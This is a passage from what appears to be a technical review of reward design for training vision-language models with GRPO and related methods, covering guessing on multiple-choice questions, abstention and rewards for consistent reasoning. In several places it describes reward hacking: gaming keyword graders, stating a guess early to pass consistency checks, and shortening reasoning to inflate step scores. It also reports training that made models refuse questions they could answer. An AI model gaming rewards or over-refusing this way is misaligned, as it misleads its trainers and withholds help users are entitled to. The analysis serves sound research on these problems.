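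These errors narrow the gap between the reward rates for right and wrong answers less than guessing does. The mixed grader rewarded 96.8% of right answers and 0.3% of wrong ones, a gap of 0.965, compared with the 0.75 calculated earlier for a four-option letter check. But the 600 responses came from models that hadn't trained against this grader. If the keyword check accepts any response containing "BMW", a model could learn to get the reward by listing many car makers.

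Rewriting also takes more computation. Each question needs only a few calls to a language model to rewrite, but every rollout on an open question needs a judge. In the longest run the paper allows, with ten passes through 5,000 questions and eight rollouts each, the grader marks 400,000 responses. If a fifth of the questions were open, the judge would mark 80,000 of those. Weak models would also learn from fewer questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered only 5.7% of the rewritten questions correctly on EMMA, a benchmark of physics and chemistry problems with images. At that rate, about 37% of groups of eight would contain a right answer.

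### What training on rewritten questions changed

Liu, Li and colleagues converted 20,000 questions, about 5,000 from ViRL39K and 15,000 from another collection, Mixed-R1. Their main comparison used the ViRL39K questions. They trained two models with GRPO and tested them on four benchmarks, in both their original form and ReVeL's rewritten form. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training questions | 3B, multiple choice | 3B, open | 7B, multiple choice | 7B, open |
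|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Multiple choice plus ordinary open questions | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Rewritten by ReVeL | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Training on multiple-choice questions improved multiple-choice scores but made both models worse at open questions. Training on the rewritten questions gave nearly the same multiple-choice scores and much better open-question scores. On open questions, the models trained on rewritten questions scored about six points higher than the untrained models, which is the gain the paper highlights, and 8.3 and 9.3 points higher than the models trained on multiple choice. With the Mixed-R1 questions, the smaller model gained 7.7 points over its untrained score and the larger one about 4.

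Part of the gain probably comes from learning the format, because ReVeL produced both the training questions and the open tests. The smaller model improved most on EMMA, from 5.7% to 18.6%, and half of the rewritten questions there require a list of true and false judgements. A model without this training could know the physics and still get such a list wrong. Without EMMA, the smaller model's gain on open questions falls from 6.7 to 4.6 points and the larger model's from 5.5 to 5.0, so format doesn't explain most of the improvement. Mixing ordinary open questions into the multiple-choice set also reversed the loss of accuracy on open questions. This is easier than rewriting every question, though it added data as well as changing the format.

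The same tests show how much multiple choice inflates scores. The paper's abstract puts the inflation at up to 20 percentage points. GPT-5's MMMU score fell by almost that much, from 79.2% to 59.5%, when the questions were rewritten as open-ended, but InternVL3-8B's fell by 27.9 points, from 60.0% to 32.1%. Random guessing among four options would add about 10 points to GPT-5's open-ended score and 17 to InternVL3-8B's, so luck could explain between half and two thirds of these drops.

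Rewriting makes some questions harder, so the rest isn't all cheating by elimination. The original format shows that exactly one option is right, and a list of true and false judgements doesn't. On rewritten questions of this kind, 63% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong responses and 72% of GPT-5's marked more than one statement as true. Rewriting can also make a question easier. The original question about Goya offers exile, military service and study as alternatives to working as court painter, while the rewritten one reveals that the answer is a job.

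### Keeping the options but improving them

When a question only works as multiple choice, the trainer can still make its options harder to exploit. Guo and colleagues got better results when the wrong options were ones the model had often chosen, and when training questions had as many options as test questions.

Plausible distractors can still give the answer away. Liu, Li and colleagues added options to a text question about the date of a resolution in the South Dakota legislature. The options were September 23, 2022; February 28, 2022; February 24, 2022; February 25, 2022; February 21, 2022; and February 24, 2021. Qwen2.5-72B gave a wrong date without the options but correctly chose February 24, 2022 when it had them. Someone who has never heard of the resolution can find the answer by taking the most common month, the most common year and the only day that appears twice. Nothing suggests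 that the model did this, but training could teach it to. Distractor writers can avoid the pattern by varying the wrong options from one another as well as from the right one.

That question comes from a larger experiment with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and a version with images. People and GPT-4.1 together wrote five plausible wrong answers for each question. Liu, Li and colleagues compared each model's multiple-choice score with its accuracy without options plus one sixth of the remaining questions, which is what random guessing would add. The models consistently scored higher. Some of the excess may be legitimate, since a model can recognise a fact that it can't recall. But six good options still give too much help if the trainer wants the model to produce the answer itself.

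Adding answer options helps only if the new ones are plausible. In the earlier example of a model that reasons soundly on 40% of attempts, going from four options to ten cuts the share of correct answers that are guesses from 27% to 13%. If the model can easily rule out all six new options, the share stays at 27%.

Another possible change is to replace the right option with "none of the above" in some questions, so that a model can't assume one of the listed answers is right. Current models handle this badly. Liu, Li and colleagues looked at MMMU questions that a model got right in the original format and wrong after this replacement. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning contradicted its choice in 63.8% of these cases, compared with 21.9% in the original format. In one example, a model reasoned that the answer was a forest and then chose "home".

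They also report that this model chose the letter of the deleted answer 40.0% of the time, and interpret this as a sign that it had memorised answer positions. If that is a share of its wrong answers, choosing randomly among the three remaining distractors would give about 33%, so the evidence for memorisation is weak. A trainer who uses "none of the above" should also include it as a wrong option, or its presence will become a cue that it is the right answer.

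Shuffling the options once removes a dataset's bias towards one answer position. Shuffling them again on every pass also prevents the model from memorising a letter for each question, which is a risk in runs with up to ten passes. The model could still memorise the text of the right option. The trainer has to leave options such as "both A and B" in place or rewrite them.

The last kind of repair is to remove questions that a model can answer without the image. With four options, random guessing gets almost every question right at least once in 16 blind attempts, so dropping every such question would remove nearly the whole dataset. Dropping only questions with eight or more correct blind answers would remove just 3% of those the model can only guess. This higher cutoff removes questions that can be answered from the text, but the model can still earn reward from lucky guesses on the rest.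 It can also discard useful practice in calculation, since blind training improved real geometry skills.

Open questions need this check too. Ye and colleagues tested two models on open questions from ViRL39K with and without the images. Gemma-3 scored 43.0% with the images and 31.2% without them, so it kept nearly three quarters of its accuracy. InternVL3-9B kept about half, falling from 26.9% to 13.0%. Removing the answer options stopped the models from picking a letter at random, but they could still answer many of the questions without the images.

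### Questions that require looking

Ye and colleagues built a training set in which looking at the image is the only practical way to earn the reward. The plot with K8 and its twin come from this set. A program places labelled points on a grid and writes a question that describes the target only by a relation, such as having the smallest y-coordinate. The model has to find the point before it can read the coordinate, a task Ye and colleagues call discovery. A second question asks only for the point's label.

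The program draws two versions of every scene. In a third of the pairs, the target moves and the answer changes, as with K8. In another third, a different point becomes the target. In the rest, something irrelevant changes and the answer stays the same, so the model also has to learn which changes to ignore. There are 720 scenes, each with two versions and two questions per version, which makes 2,880 questions in total.

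Only about 0.3% of the untrained model's answers to these questions were right without the image. Ye and colleagues call this share the blind reward opportunity. The questions also had to be learnable. On 92.9% of them, the model did better with the image and gave both right and wrong answers. Seeing the image raised the chance of a right answer by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with 13 on ViRL39K.

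The training scenes had 8 or 12 points, and the main test used new scenes with 20. Accuracy on the discovery questions rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps of ordinary GRPO and to 87.5% after 100. Accuracy also rose on questions the model hadn't trained on, from 62% to 95% when the question named the point and from 61% to 89% when an arrow also marked it. The vision encoder was frozen throughout.

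Replacing the test images with grey canvases reduced the trained model's accuracy to zero. In a second control, replacing the training images with grey canvases removed essentially all of the gain, and across four pairs of 30-step runs, the models trained on real images finished 35 points ahead. But the model trained on grey canvases had almost nothing to learn from, because its average reward for correct answers was still only 3% at step 30. This control therefore confirms that the model can't earn reward from the text alone, but it can't separate learning to use the images from other effects of reward, such as learning what kind of answer the task requires.

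A third control handles this better. Ye and colleagues kept the real images and added a caption to each prompt, written by a larger model that hadn't seen the question. By step 30, the model with captions was also answering at least 97% of its training questions correctly. But on 20-point scenes tested with the image alone, its accuracy had risen by only 12.0 percentage points, compared with 32.3 for models trained without captions. The images, rewards and number of steps were the same. Giving the model its caption at test time didn't close the gap, since accuracy still reached at most 65.5%. Captions of crowded plots are probably too incomplete to rely on, because an untrained model could answer only 13% of the 20-point questions from them. Trainers who add image descriptions to help a weak model should expect similarly smaller gains.

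It is uncertain how much of this carries over to photographs. After the full run, paired accuracy on the named points described earlier, which Ye and colleagues had made before the training set, rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. Scores on two tests in other visual formats, tables and marked plots, changed by at most 5.3 points. The model had little room to improve on the tables, where it started at 99.3%, but plenty on the marked plots, where it started at 67.3%.

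Mixing the scenes with ordinary questions gives a second indication. The table shows single 30-step runs of the 7-billion-parameter model. The discovery figures come from a set of 20-point scenes that the researchers used to track progress.

| Share of constructed scenes | Gain in discovery | Accuracy on ordinary ViRL39K questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.9% |
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
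| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

A training mixture with one third constructed scenes gave more than 80% of the gain in discovery. Ye and colleagues emphasise that this mixture kept the untrained model's accuracy on ordinary questions, but it also lost most of the improvement that ordinary training produced. On BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, the model trained on the mixture scored 54.7% and the untrained model 53.6%. This difference is too small to be evidence of better perception outside the plots. Training only on the constructed scenes made the model clearly worse at ordinary questions, mainly multiple-choice ones.

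Photographs also make such questions harder to write. A program that draws a plot can record every answer, but a person or another model has to label a photograph. Everyday scenes are predictable, so a blind model will often guess correctly, for example that a banana is yellow. Editing a photograph to change one fact can leave traces that a model could learn to detect. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two versions of their plots apart using file size and image statistics, and even with these simple plots, some sets narrowly failed the check. But the blind reward opportunity is easy to measure for any question, so a trainer could use it to choose among existing questions about photographs before trying to build new ones.

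### Taking marks off for wrong answers

School exams often discourage guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies exam marking schemes to language models, describes the usual rule for a question with k options. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1/(k − 1), and no answer earns 0. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a mark, so a random guess averages 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0, the same as leaving the question blank.

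In GRPO, this rule has no effect if every response is either right or wrong. If r is the ordinary reward of 1 or 0, the new reward is

r′ = r × k/(k − 1) − 1/(k − 1)

Negative marking multiplies every reward by the same positive number and then subtracts the same amount from each. Subtracting the group's mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier. In the earlier example, two of eight rollouts were right, and the advantages were +1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. If right answers instead score 1 and wrong ones −0.333, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.577. The advantages are still 1/0.577 = +1.73 and −0.333/0.577 = −0.58, so a lucky guess earns the same advantage as before. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) explains that when rewards take only two values, the advantages depend only on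 the share of right answers.

Under RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, subtracting marks for wrong answers makes every advantage a third larger on four-option questions, much like raising the learning rate. A separate format reward also changes the result under GRPO, because a group can then contain more than two reward values. Subtracting marks then makes wrong answers count for more relative to missing tags, but it still doesn't distinguish a lucky answer from a reasoned one.

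Under another exam rule in *Check The Scoreboard*, test-takers earn 1/(k − 1) for each wrong option they cross out and lose a full mark if they cross out the right answer. This produces more than two reward values, so it would affect GRPO training. But it also rewards a model for ruling out absurd options, a habit that weak distractors already encourage.

### Letting the model abstain

Negative marking starts to matter once the model can abstain from answering. Suppose that two of eight rollouts are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The table gives their GRPO advantages when an abstention earns 0.

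| Mark for a wrong answer | Right | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| −1/3 | +1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| −1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |

With no penalty, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. With a penalty of λ, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 25% for λ = 1/3 and 50% for λ = 1. A third of the attempted answers in the example are right, so answering scores better than abstaining under the exam rule (λ = 1/3) but worse under the larger penalty. The exam rule is a weak deterrent because a model that can eliminate one of the four options should still guess.

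Bottman and Oblomkov tested the break-even point by training a text model on school mathematics. The model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering should raise its average score if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 2.3 (0.701/0.299). The model almost entirely stopped answering when the penalty was roughly 9, but it kept answering when the penalty was about 2.9, even though that is above the break-even point. As on the logic puzzles described earlier, improvement during training may have made answering worthwhile again.

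In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO on four-option medical questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option. They gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows the percentages of right, wrong and abstaining responses for two text models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion).

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Granite: right / wrong / abstains | Qwen: right / wrong / abstains |
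|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

As expected, neither model abstains when the break-even chance equals that of a random guess, and both abstain more when the reward for abstaining is higher. Granite's abstention rate rose from 7% to 78% to 100% in two steps, so it presumably gave up on many questions that it could have answered. The Qwen results offer little support for Jha and colleagues' conclusion that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. With a reward of 0, Qwen gave about as many wrong answers as before training and ten points fewer right ones. With a reward of 0.3, right and wrong answers each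 fell by 17 points, which leaves the user no better off if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Training can also make a model refuse questions it can answer correctly. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained text models on trivia with a penalty for wrong answers. The mix of questions was hard enough that answering everything would lose marks on average. They tracked 500 questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly about 95% of the time when it had to answer. Within ten steps, the model's median probability of attempting one of these questions fell from 1 to below 0.01. This didn't happen when they removed the reward updates from the hard questions, so the refusals had spread from the hard questions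 to the easy ones.

The usual safeguards didn't catch this. The average reward rises towards zero as the model answers less and so makes fewer mistakes, which looks like progress. The KL penalty should pull the model back towards its original behaviour, but its effect weakens as answers become rare. A 7-billion-parameter model took more than 6,000 steps to start answering again. Dividing by the standard deviation wasn't the cause, because these runs used RLOO, which doesn't do that.

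That division causes another problem. If seven of eight rollouts abstain and one answers, the group again has only two reward values, so the answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1/3 or 9. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, GRPO behaves as if the penalty were 1 and the break-even chance 50%. If the model gets a four-option question right 40% of the time, GRPO would then discourage answering, although the exam rule is meant to encourage it.

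Groups with no right answers cause a related failure. *KARL* (2026) found that early in training, groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions have the most influence on whether a model abstains. Abstaining always earns the higher reward in such a group, so the model may learn to abstain before it finds any right answers. These groups would be common on hard open questions. They are less common on four-option questions, where six random guesses are all wrong only 18% of the time. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that one method, UCPO, sets all advantages to zero in any group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) instead adjusts the reward for abstaining according to the question's difficulty.

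Che and colleagues propose that the model should always answer during training and also report its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The last part is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. The weight α must be above 1, or a model could gain by deliberately getting hard questions wrong and reporting no confidence. After training, the developer chooses a confidence level below which the system withholds the answer. With α = 2, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so a version in which the model writes the number itself is still untested.

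Lucky guesses still benefit during training under this reward. If every rollout in a group guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence, there are still only two reward values, so GRPO gives the lucky ones the same advantage as before. Knowing when the model is guessing would help users, but the trainer would still need better questions to stop guesses from earning reward.

These training experiments all used text, and images add reasons to abstain that don't arise in trivia questions. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, altered answerable questions so that the image or text no longer held enough evidence to answer them. With ordinary prompts, three leading vision-language models rarely abstained. They abstained more often when the image or text was missing than when it was degraded or contradictory, in which case they tried to interpret it. To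 cover these harder cases, a training set for abstention would need blurred, cropped and conflicting images as well as blank ones, all with "I don't know" as the right answer. It would also need enough answerable questions that a model couldn't score well by always abstaining.

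## Rewarding reasoning that supports the answer

Better questions make lucky answers rarer, but an outcome reward still gives full credit to those that remain. Several teams have therefore added a reward that depends on the reasoning. Some measure only whether the reasoning leads to the model's answer, while others are meant to measure whether the reasoning is sound. Most experiments use models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, usually from the Qwen2.5-VL family.

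### Asking again after shuffling the options

Huang and colleagues turned the shuffle test described earlier into a reward called ACRE. After each rollout, the model answers again from the same reasoning with the options reordered. The rollout's reward is

R = r + r_c

Here r is the ordinary reward for the first answer and r_c is a bonus that depends on both answers. The table gives the bonuses that worked best. The totals include 1 for a right first answer but not the rewards for format and length.

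| First answer | Answer after the shuffle | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

The paper describes ACRE as giving a high reward only when both answers are right, but with these bonuses, a right answer that changes after the shuffle loses only 0.1 out of 2. The reward changes more for wrong answers, which now earn 0.9 if their reasoning leads to the right option on the second try.

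To see how this affects an update, suppose the model writes eight responses to a question that asks for the length of a side. The options are 5, 6, 7 and 9 cm, and the right answer is 7 cm.

| Rollouts | What happens | GRPO reward | GRPO advantage | ACRE reward | ACRE advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sound reasoning, 7 cm both times | 1 | +1.29 | 2.0 | +1.27 |
| 1 | Reasoning gets nowhere, guesses 7 cm, then 5 cm | 1 | +1.29 | 1.9 | +1.15 |
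| 1 | Sound reasoning but the wrong letter, then 7 cm | 0 | −0.77 | 0.9 | −0.03 |
| 2 | Misreads the diagram, 9 cm both times | 0 | −0.77 | 0.3 | −0.74 |
| 2 | Reasoning gets nowhere, guesses 5 cm, then 6 cm | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | −1.09 |

The lucky guess still gets almost the same advantage as sound reasoning. The biggest change is for the rollout that reasoned well and then chose the wrong letter, whose penalty drops from clear to almost none. ACRE therefore mainly protects sound reasoning from being penalized when the model slips in choosing a letter. That could matter a lot if such slips are as common as the 18.4% that Huang and colleagues measured for Video-R1-7B. But the advantage applies to every token, so the update also does little to discourage the wrong letter.

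Small differences in reward matter more when the first answers in a group are all right or all wrong. If all eight are right and four of them change after the shuffle, the rewards are 2.0 and 1.9, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. If all eight are wrong, and four repeat their wrong answer while the others switch to a different wrong one, the advantages are again +1 and −1. The model would learn nothing from that second group under plain GRPO, but ACRE trains it to repeat its wrong answers.

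When Huang and colleagues removed the 0.3 bonus for repeating a wrong answer, accuracy on the video benchmark MMVU fell from 65.6% to 64.3%. Raising the bonus to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 62.9%. They suggest that the bonus stabilises learning by encouraging consistent reasoning. They report one score for each setting, so the 1.3-point drop from removing the bonus could be due to chance.

Compared with plain GRPO on the same 9,200 questions, ACRE raised average accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on three video benchmarks and by 1.5 on two mathematics benchmarks. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose by 4.8 points, compared with 1.5 and 0.3 on the other two. Huang and colleagues used MMVU to choose the bonuses, so its gain is probably somewhat inflated. But the five other settings they tried still beat plain GRPO on MMVU by 2.1 to 3.7 points, so selection is unlikely to explain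 all of the gain. In a comparison on video questions alone, ACRE used only 24% more GPU time, because its second pass generates an answer but no new reasoning.

A model can pass the shuffle test by writing its guess into the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the side is 7 cm", the second answer will almost always be 7 cm too, however the model arrived at that number. On a four-option question, a model that commits to a random guess averages a reward of 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.725, and one that guesses afresh each time averages 0.706. The incentive to commit to a guess is small, but a lucky written-down guess earns as much as a derivation. ACRE also can't be used on open questions, because they have no answer options to shuffle.

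### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Xu and colleagues test whether the reasoning determines the answer before the model has finished writing it. Their method, self-consistency sampling, cuts off a response partway through, adds a random amount of noise to the image, and has the model finish the response several times. With RLOO, they kept the first 80% of each response and generated four new endings. The reward for agreement is

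r_con = c(N − |A|)/N

N is the number of new endings, |A| is the number of different answers among them, and c sets the weight of the reward. With four endings, the reward is 0.75c if they all agree and 0 if they all differ. The training program adds this reward to the usual rewards for format and a correct answer.

The idea is that sound reasoning leads to one answer, while a model that guesses will spread its answers over the options. Four random picks from four options include 2.73 different answers on average, which gives a reward of about 0.32c, so reliable reasoning earns about 0.43c more than guessing.

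However, the formula does not depend on whether the answers are right. A model that misreads a diagram the same way every time gets the full 0.75c. A right answer still earns at least 1 from the ordinary reward, so a stable wrong answer can outscore it only if c is above 4/3. But when every answer in a group is wrong and correctly formatted, only the agreement reward varies, so the update favors the most stable wrong answers.

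The published algorithm also compares the new endings only with one another, not with the original answer. If a response's reasoning points to B but it happens to choose the correct option, C, all four new endings may choose B, and the response would get the full reward for both correctness and consistency. As with ACRE, a model can also earn the consistency reward by stating its guess before the cut. Including the original answer in the set A would fix the first problem but not the second.

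The paper's headline gain of 7.7 points comes from RLOO. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO, GRPO and two variants of a related method, REINFORCE++.

| Algorithm | Without the agreement reward | With it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6% | 64.5% | 0.9 |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | 61.3% | 63.0% | 1.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 60.9% | 62.9% | 2.0 |
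| RLOO | 57.8% | 65.5% | 7.7 |

The gain was 6.8 points larger with RLOO than with GRPO, mostly because plain RLOO scored 5.8 points lower than plain GRPO. The final score was only 1.0 point higher with RLOO. Plain RLOO did worse even than imitating the correct answers, which reached 58.6%, so it left a lot of room for improvement. It is unclear why plain RLOO did so poorly. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and Wang, Xu and colleagues also ran it without the small KL penalty they used for GRPO.

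The gain of 0.9 is more relevant to someone who already uses GRPO, but it depends on the settings. With RLOO's settings of 80% and four endings, GRPO scored 63.2%, slightly below its score without the agreement reward. Training with RLOO took 38% longer (17.2 hours instead of 12.5), which seems to contradict the abstract's description of the extra computation as negligible.

The evidence for better reasoning is weaker than the evidence for higher accuracy. After training with self-consistency sampling, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning fell from the 25% reported earlier to 21.2%. This is a drop from 150 to 127 of 600 cases, which could be due to chance. The comparison is also only with the untrained model, so it can't separate the effect of the agreement reward from that of reinforcement learning in general.

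### Scoring each step

Agreement tests can't distinguish a repeated mistake from a sound argument. A process reward model, or step scorer, addresses this by estimating whether each step of the reasoning is correct. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) trained one for math problems that include images, based on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Part of its training data came from incorrect solutions. To find the first error in each one, a program had the model continue the solution from a point in the middle. If any continuation reached the right answer, the program searched for the error after that point, and otherwise before it. It repeated this until it found the first wrong step. Another 302,000 examples contained a deliberate misreading of the image, with every step from there on marked wrong.

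This way of locating errors works better for open questions than for multiple choice. If the reasoning is already wrong, eight continuations that end in random guesses among four options will include at least one right answer about 90% of the time, so the program would place the error too late.

Adding a step scorer's scores to the reward, which is the obvious way to use them, resulted in lower final test accuracy than plain GRPO. The researchers tried both adding the average score to the outcome reward and rewarding each step separately. In both versions, responses also became shorter, with fewer steps.

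This happens partly because the scorer's training data label every step after an error as wrong, so the scorer learns to give later steps low scores. A model can then raise its average score by stopping early or by writing safe steps that restate the question. For example, three steps that copy lengths from a diagram might average 0.95 without solving anything, while a full solution averages 0.80 because its later steps are harder. When all the answers in a group are wrong, the update depends on the step scores and favors the short response.

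The researchers found that the scorer remained fairly good at comparing solutions and spotting errors during training, even though its absolute scores were unreliable as a target. Their method, PS-GRPO, therefore uses only sudden drops in its scores. If s_j is the score of step j, the largest relative drop is

δ = max over j of (s_j − s_{j+1})/s_j

A right answer earns 1 if δ is below 0.3 and 0.5 otherwise, and a wrong answer earns 0 however good its steps look. For example, if the scores are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50, the drop from 0.85 to 0.50 is 41%, so a right answer would earn 0.5. In the group of eight above, if the scorer flagged only the lucky guess, that rollout's advantage would fall from +1.29 to +0.44, while the advantage of each of the two sound rollouts would rise to +1.60.

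PS-GRPO raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 54.7% to 58.2%. The paper gives its relative improvement as 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for plain GRPO. Removing the whole reward when the scorer detected a drop gave only 56.3%. Ding and colleagues had better results with a full penalty in text-only mathematics, perhaps because their checker was more reliable. PS-GRPO also requires building and training the scorer, then running it once over every rollout.

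The rule has gaps that a model could learn to exploit. Reasoning that is poor from the first step can score low at every step, so its scores never drop. Scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45 fall by half overall, but no single drop reaches 30%. A response with only one step can't have a drop.

PS-GRPO also has no effect when every right answer in a group is a flagged guess, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change in reward, as it does with negative marking. Questions that the model can only guess therefore remain a problem.

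### Ranking the right answers

Jia and colleagues compared several rewards for reasoning by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with each one. Every run used GRPO with eight rollouts per question and made two passes over the ViRL39K questions. In one version, the reward included the average score from a step scorer that could see the image. In another, it included a score between 0 and 1 from a text-only judge, which marked each response separately.

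Their own method has the judge rank all the right answers to a question together, with ties allowed. If K rollouts are right, one that beats b others and ties with t gets

s = (b + t/2)/(K − 1)

The program subtracts the average of these scores, so ranking only moves reward from weaker right answers to stronger ones. Wrong answers get no reward. In the group of eight, if the judge tied the two sound solutions and ranked the lucky guess last, each sound solution would get a reward of 1.25 and an advantage of +1.65, while the lucky guess would get a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of +0.24.

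The table gives average results on five benchmarks. As before, an answer counts as supported if a judge model finds that the reasoning leads to it.

| Reward | Right answers | Right and supported |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Right answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| With average step score | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| With a judge's score for each response | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| With a ranking of right answers | 55.9% | 54.7% |

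As in the PS-GRPO experiments, the step scorer did worse than the plain outcome reward when its scores went directly into the reward. It kept right but unsupported answers to 2.3%, compared with 6.2% under the outcome reward, but lost nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The comparison did not include PS-GRPO, ACRE or self-consistency sampling.

Ranking gave the best results, but the comparison doesn't show that ranking itself is better than scoring responses separately. Only the ranking judge saw the reference answer. The judge that scored responses separately also gave marks to wrong answers, so tidy but mistaken reasoning could score as high as a right answer with worthless reasoning. A fairer comparison would put the reference answer in the scoring judge's prompt and have it score only right answers.

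Jia and colleagues also argue that ranking is more stable than separate scoring, because its rewards varied less when they reran the judge on the same responses. Part of this stability is automatic, since wrong answers always get a ranking reward of zero. The clearer advantage is that ranking needs only one call to the judge for a whole group, while separate scoring needs eight.

Ranking improved accuracy only on multiple-choice questions, where it raised the share of right answers to 58.7%, from 55.8% with the outcome reward. On open questions, both rewards gave 44.7%, but ranking cut the share of responses with a mismatch from 14.7% to 2.7%. For open questions, ranking might therefore produce more trustworthy explanations but no more right answers.

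Ranking can't help when a group has only one right answer, because there is no other right answer to compare it with. If that answer is a lucky guess, it keeps its full advantage of +2.65. The judge also doesn't receive the image, so it could rank a fluent argument about invented details first.

### Combining the rewards without losing accuracy

A reward for consistency can compete with the reward for a correct answer. *Faithful GRPO* compares several ways to combine them in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on multiple-choice spatial questions. A text-only judge scores consistency as 1 if the answer follows from the reasoning and 0 if it doesn't. Most versions also reward accurate references to the image.

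| How the rewards are combined | Accuracy | Mismatched responses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and image rewards added | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and image rewards as multipliers | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Consistency only, separate advantage | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Consistency and image rewards, separate advantages, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| The same, with adjustable weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

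In the last three versions, the program calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds them. In the first version of these three and in the last, it also adjusts the weight of each reward during training. If λ is the weight for consistency, τ the target and c̄ the share of consistent responses in the batch, then

λ ← λ + 0.05(τ − c̄)

The target is 0.95, and the weight λ stays between 0 and 5. If only 80% of responses are consistent, λ rises by 0.0075. Only right answers count towards this share, because otherwise the model could meet the target with coherent arguments for wrong answers. Neither ACRE nor self-consistency sampling has this safeguard.

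Cao and colleagues found much the same pattern using a small text classifier as the checker. They trained it on examples labelled by GPT-5 and used its estimated probability that the reasoning supports the answer as the reward. For a 7-billion-parameter model, simply adding this consistency reward produced the fewest mismatches but also the lowest accuracy. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 53.2% with plain GRPO, 52.9% with the added reward and 54.6% with separate advantages, while mismatches averaged 12.5%, 3.2% and 5.6% respectively.

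They attribute this to consistency dominating the update late in training, when the answers in a group are often all right or all wrong but consistency still varies. Separate advantages limit the influence of consistency through a fixed weight but don't remove the problem. If the classifier gives four responses 0.98 and four 0.99, dividing by the standard deviation turns this trivial difference into advantages of −1 and +1, and a weight of 0.5 still leaves −0.5 and +0.5. The classifier was right on only 81% of the mathematics examples, so such differences may often be noise.

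Their reward also goes to wrong answers with matching reasoning. On MathVision, right answers with matching reasoning rose from 9.1% to 15.5% of all responses, while wrong answers with matching reasoning rose from 30.2% to 53.8%. Almost four fifths of the added consistency was in wrong answers. A falling mismatch rate is therefore not evidence that the reasoning has improved, though it may still help a user, who can find the error in an argument more easily if the argument really leads to the answer.

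When Cao and colleagues replaced the classifier with a stronger checker, GPT-4o-mini, in a run on spatial questions, mismatches fell further, but accuracy was 75.3%, below the 78.2% with the classifier and 77.8% with plain GRPO.

Newer methods tie the reasoning more closely to the right answer. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) trains models to find objects in images. It rewards reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable if the predicted box overlaps the target, and penalises such reasoning if the box largely misses. This avoids rewarding a coherent argument about the wrong object, though a lucky guess stated in the reasoning would still make the reference answer more probable. *Genesis* (2026) uses a judge to look for contradictions and circular reasoning between neighbouring steps. This could catch some arguments that reach the right answer without supporting it, but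 it depends on the judge in the ways discussed earlier.

### Training on puzzles

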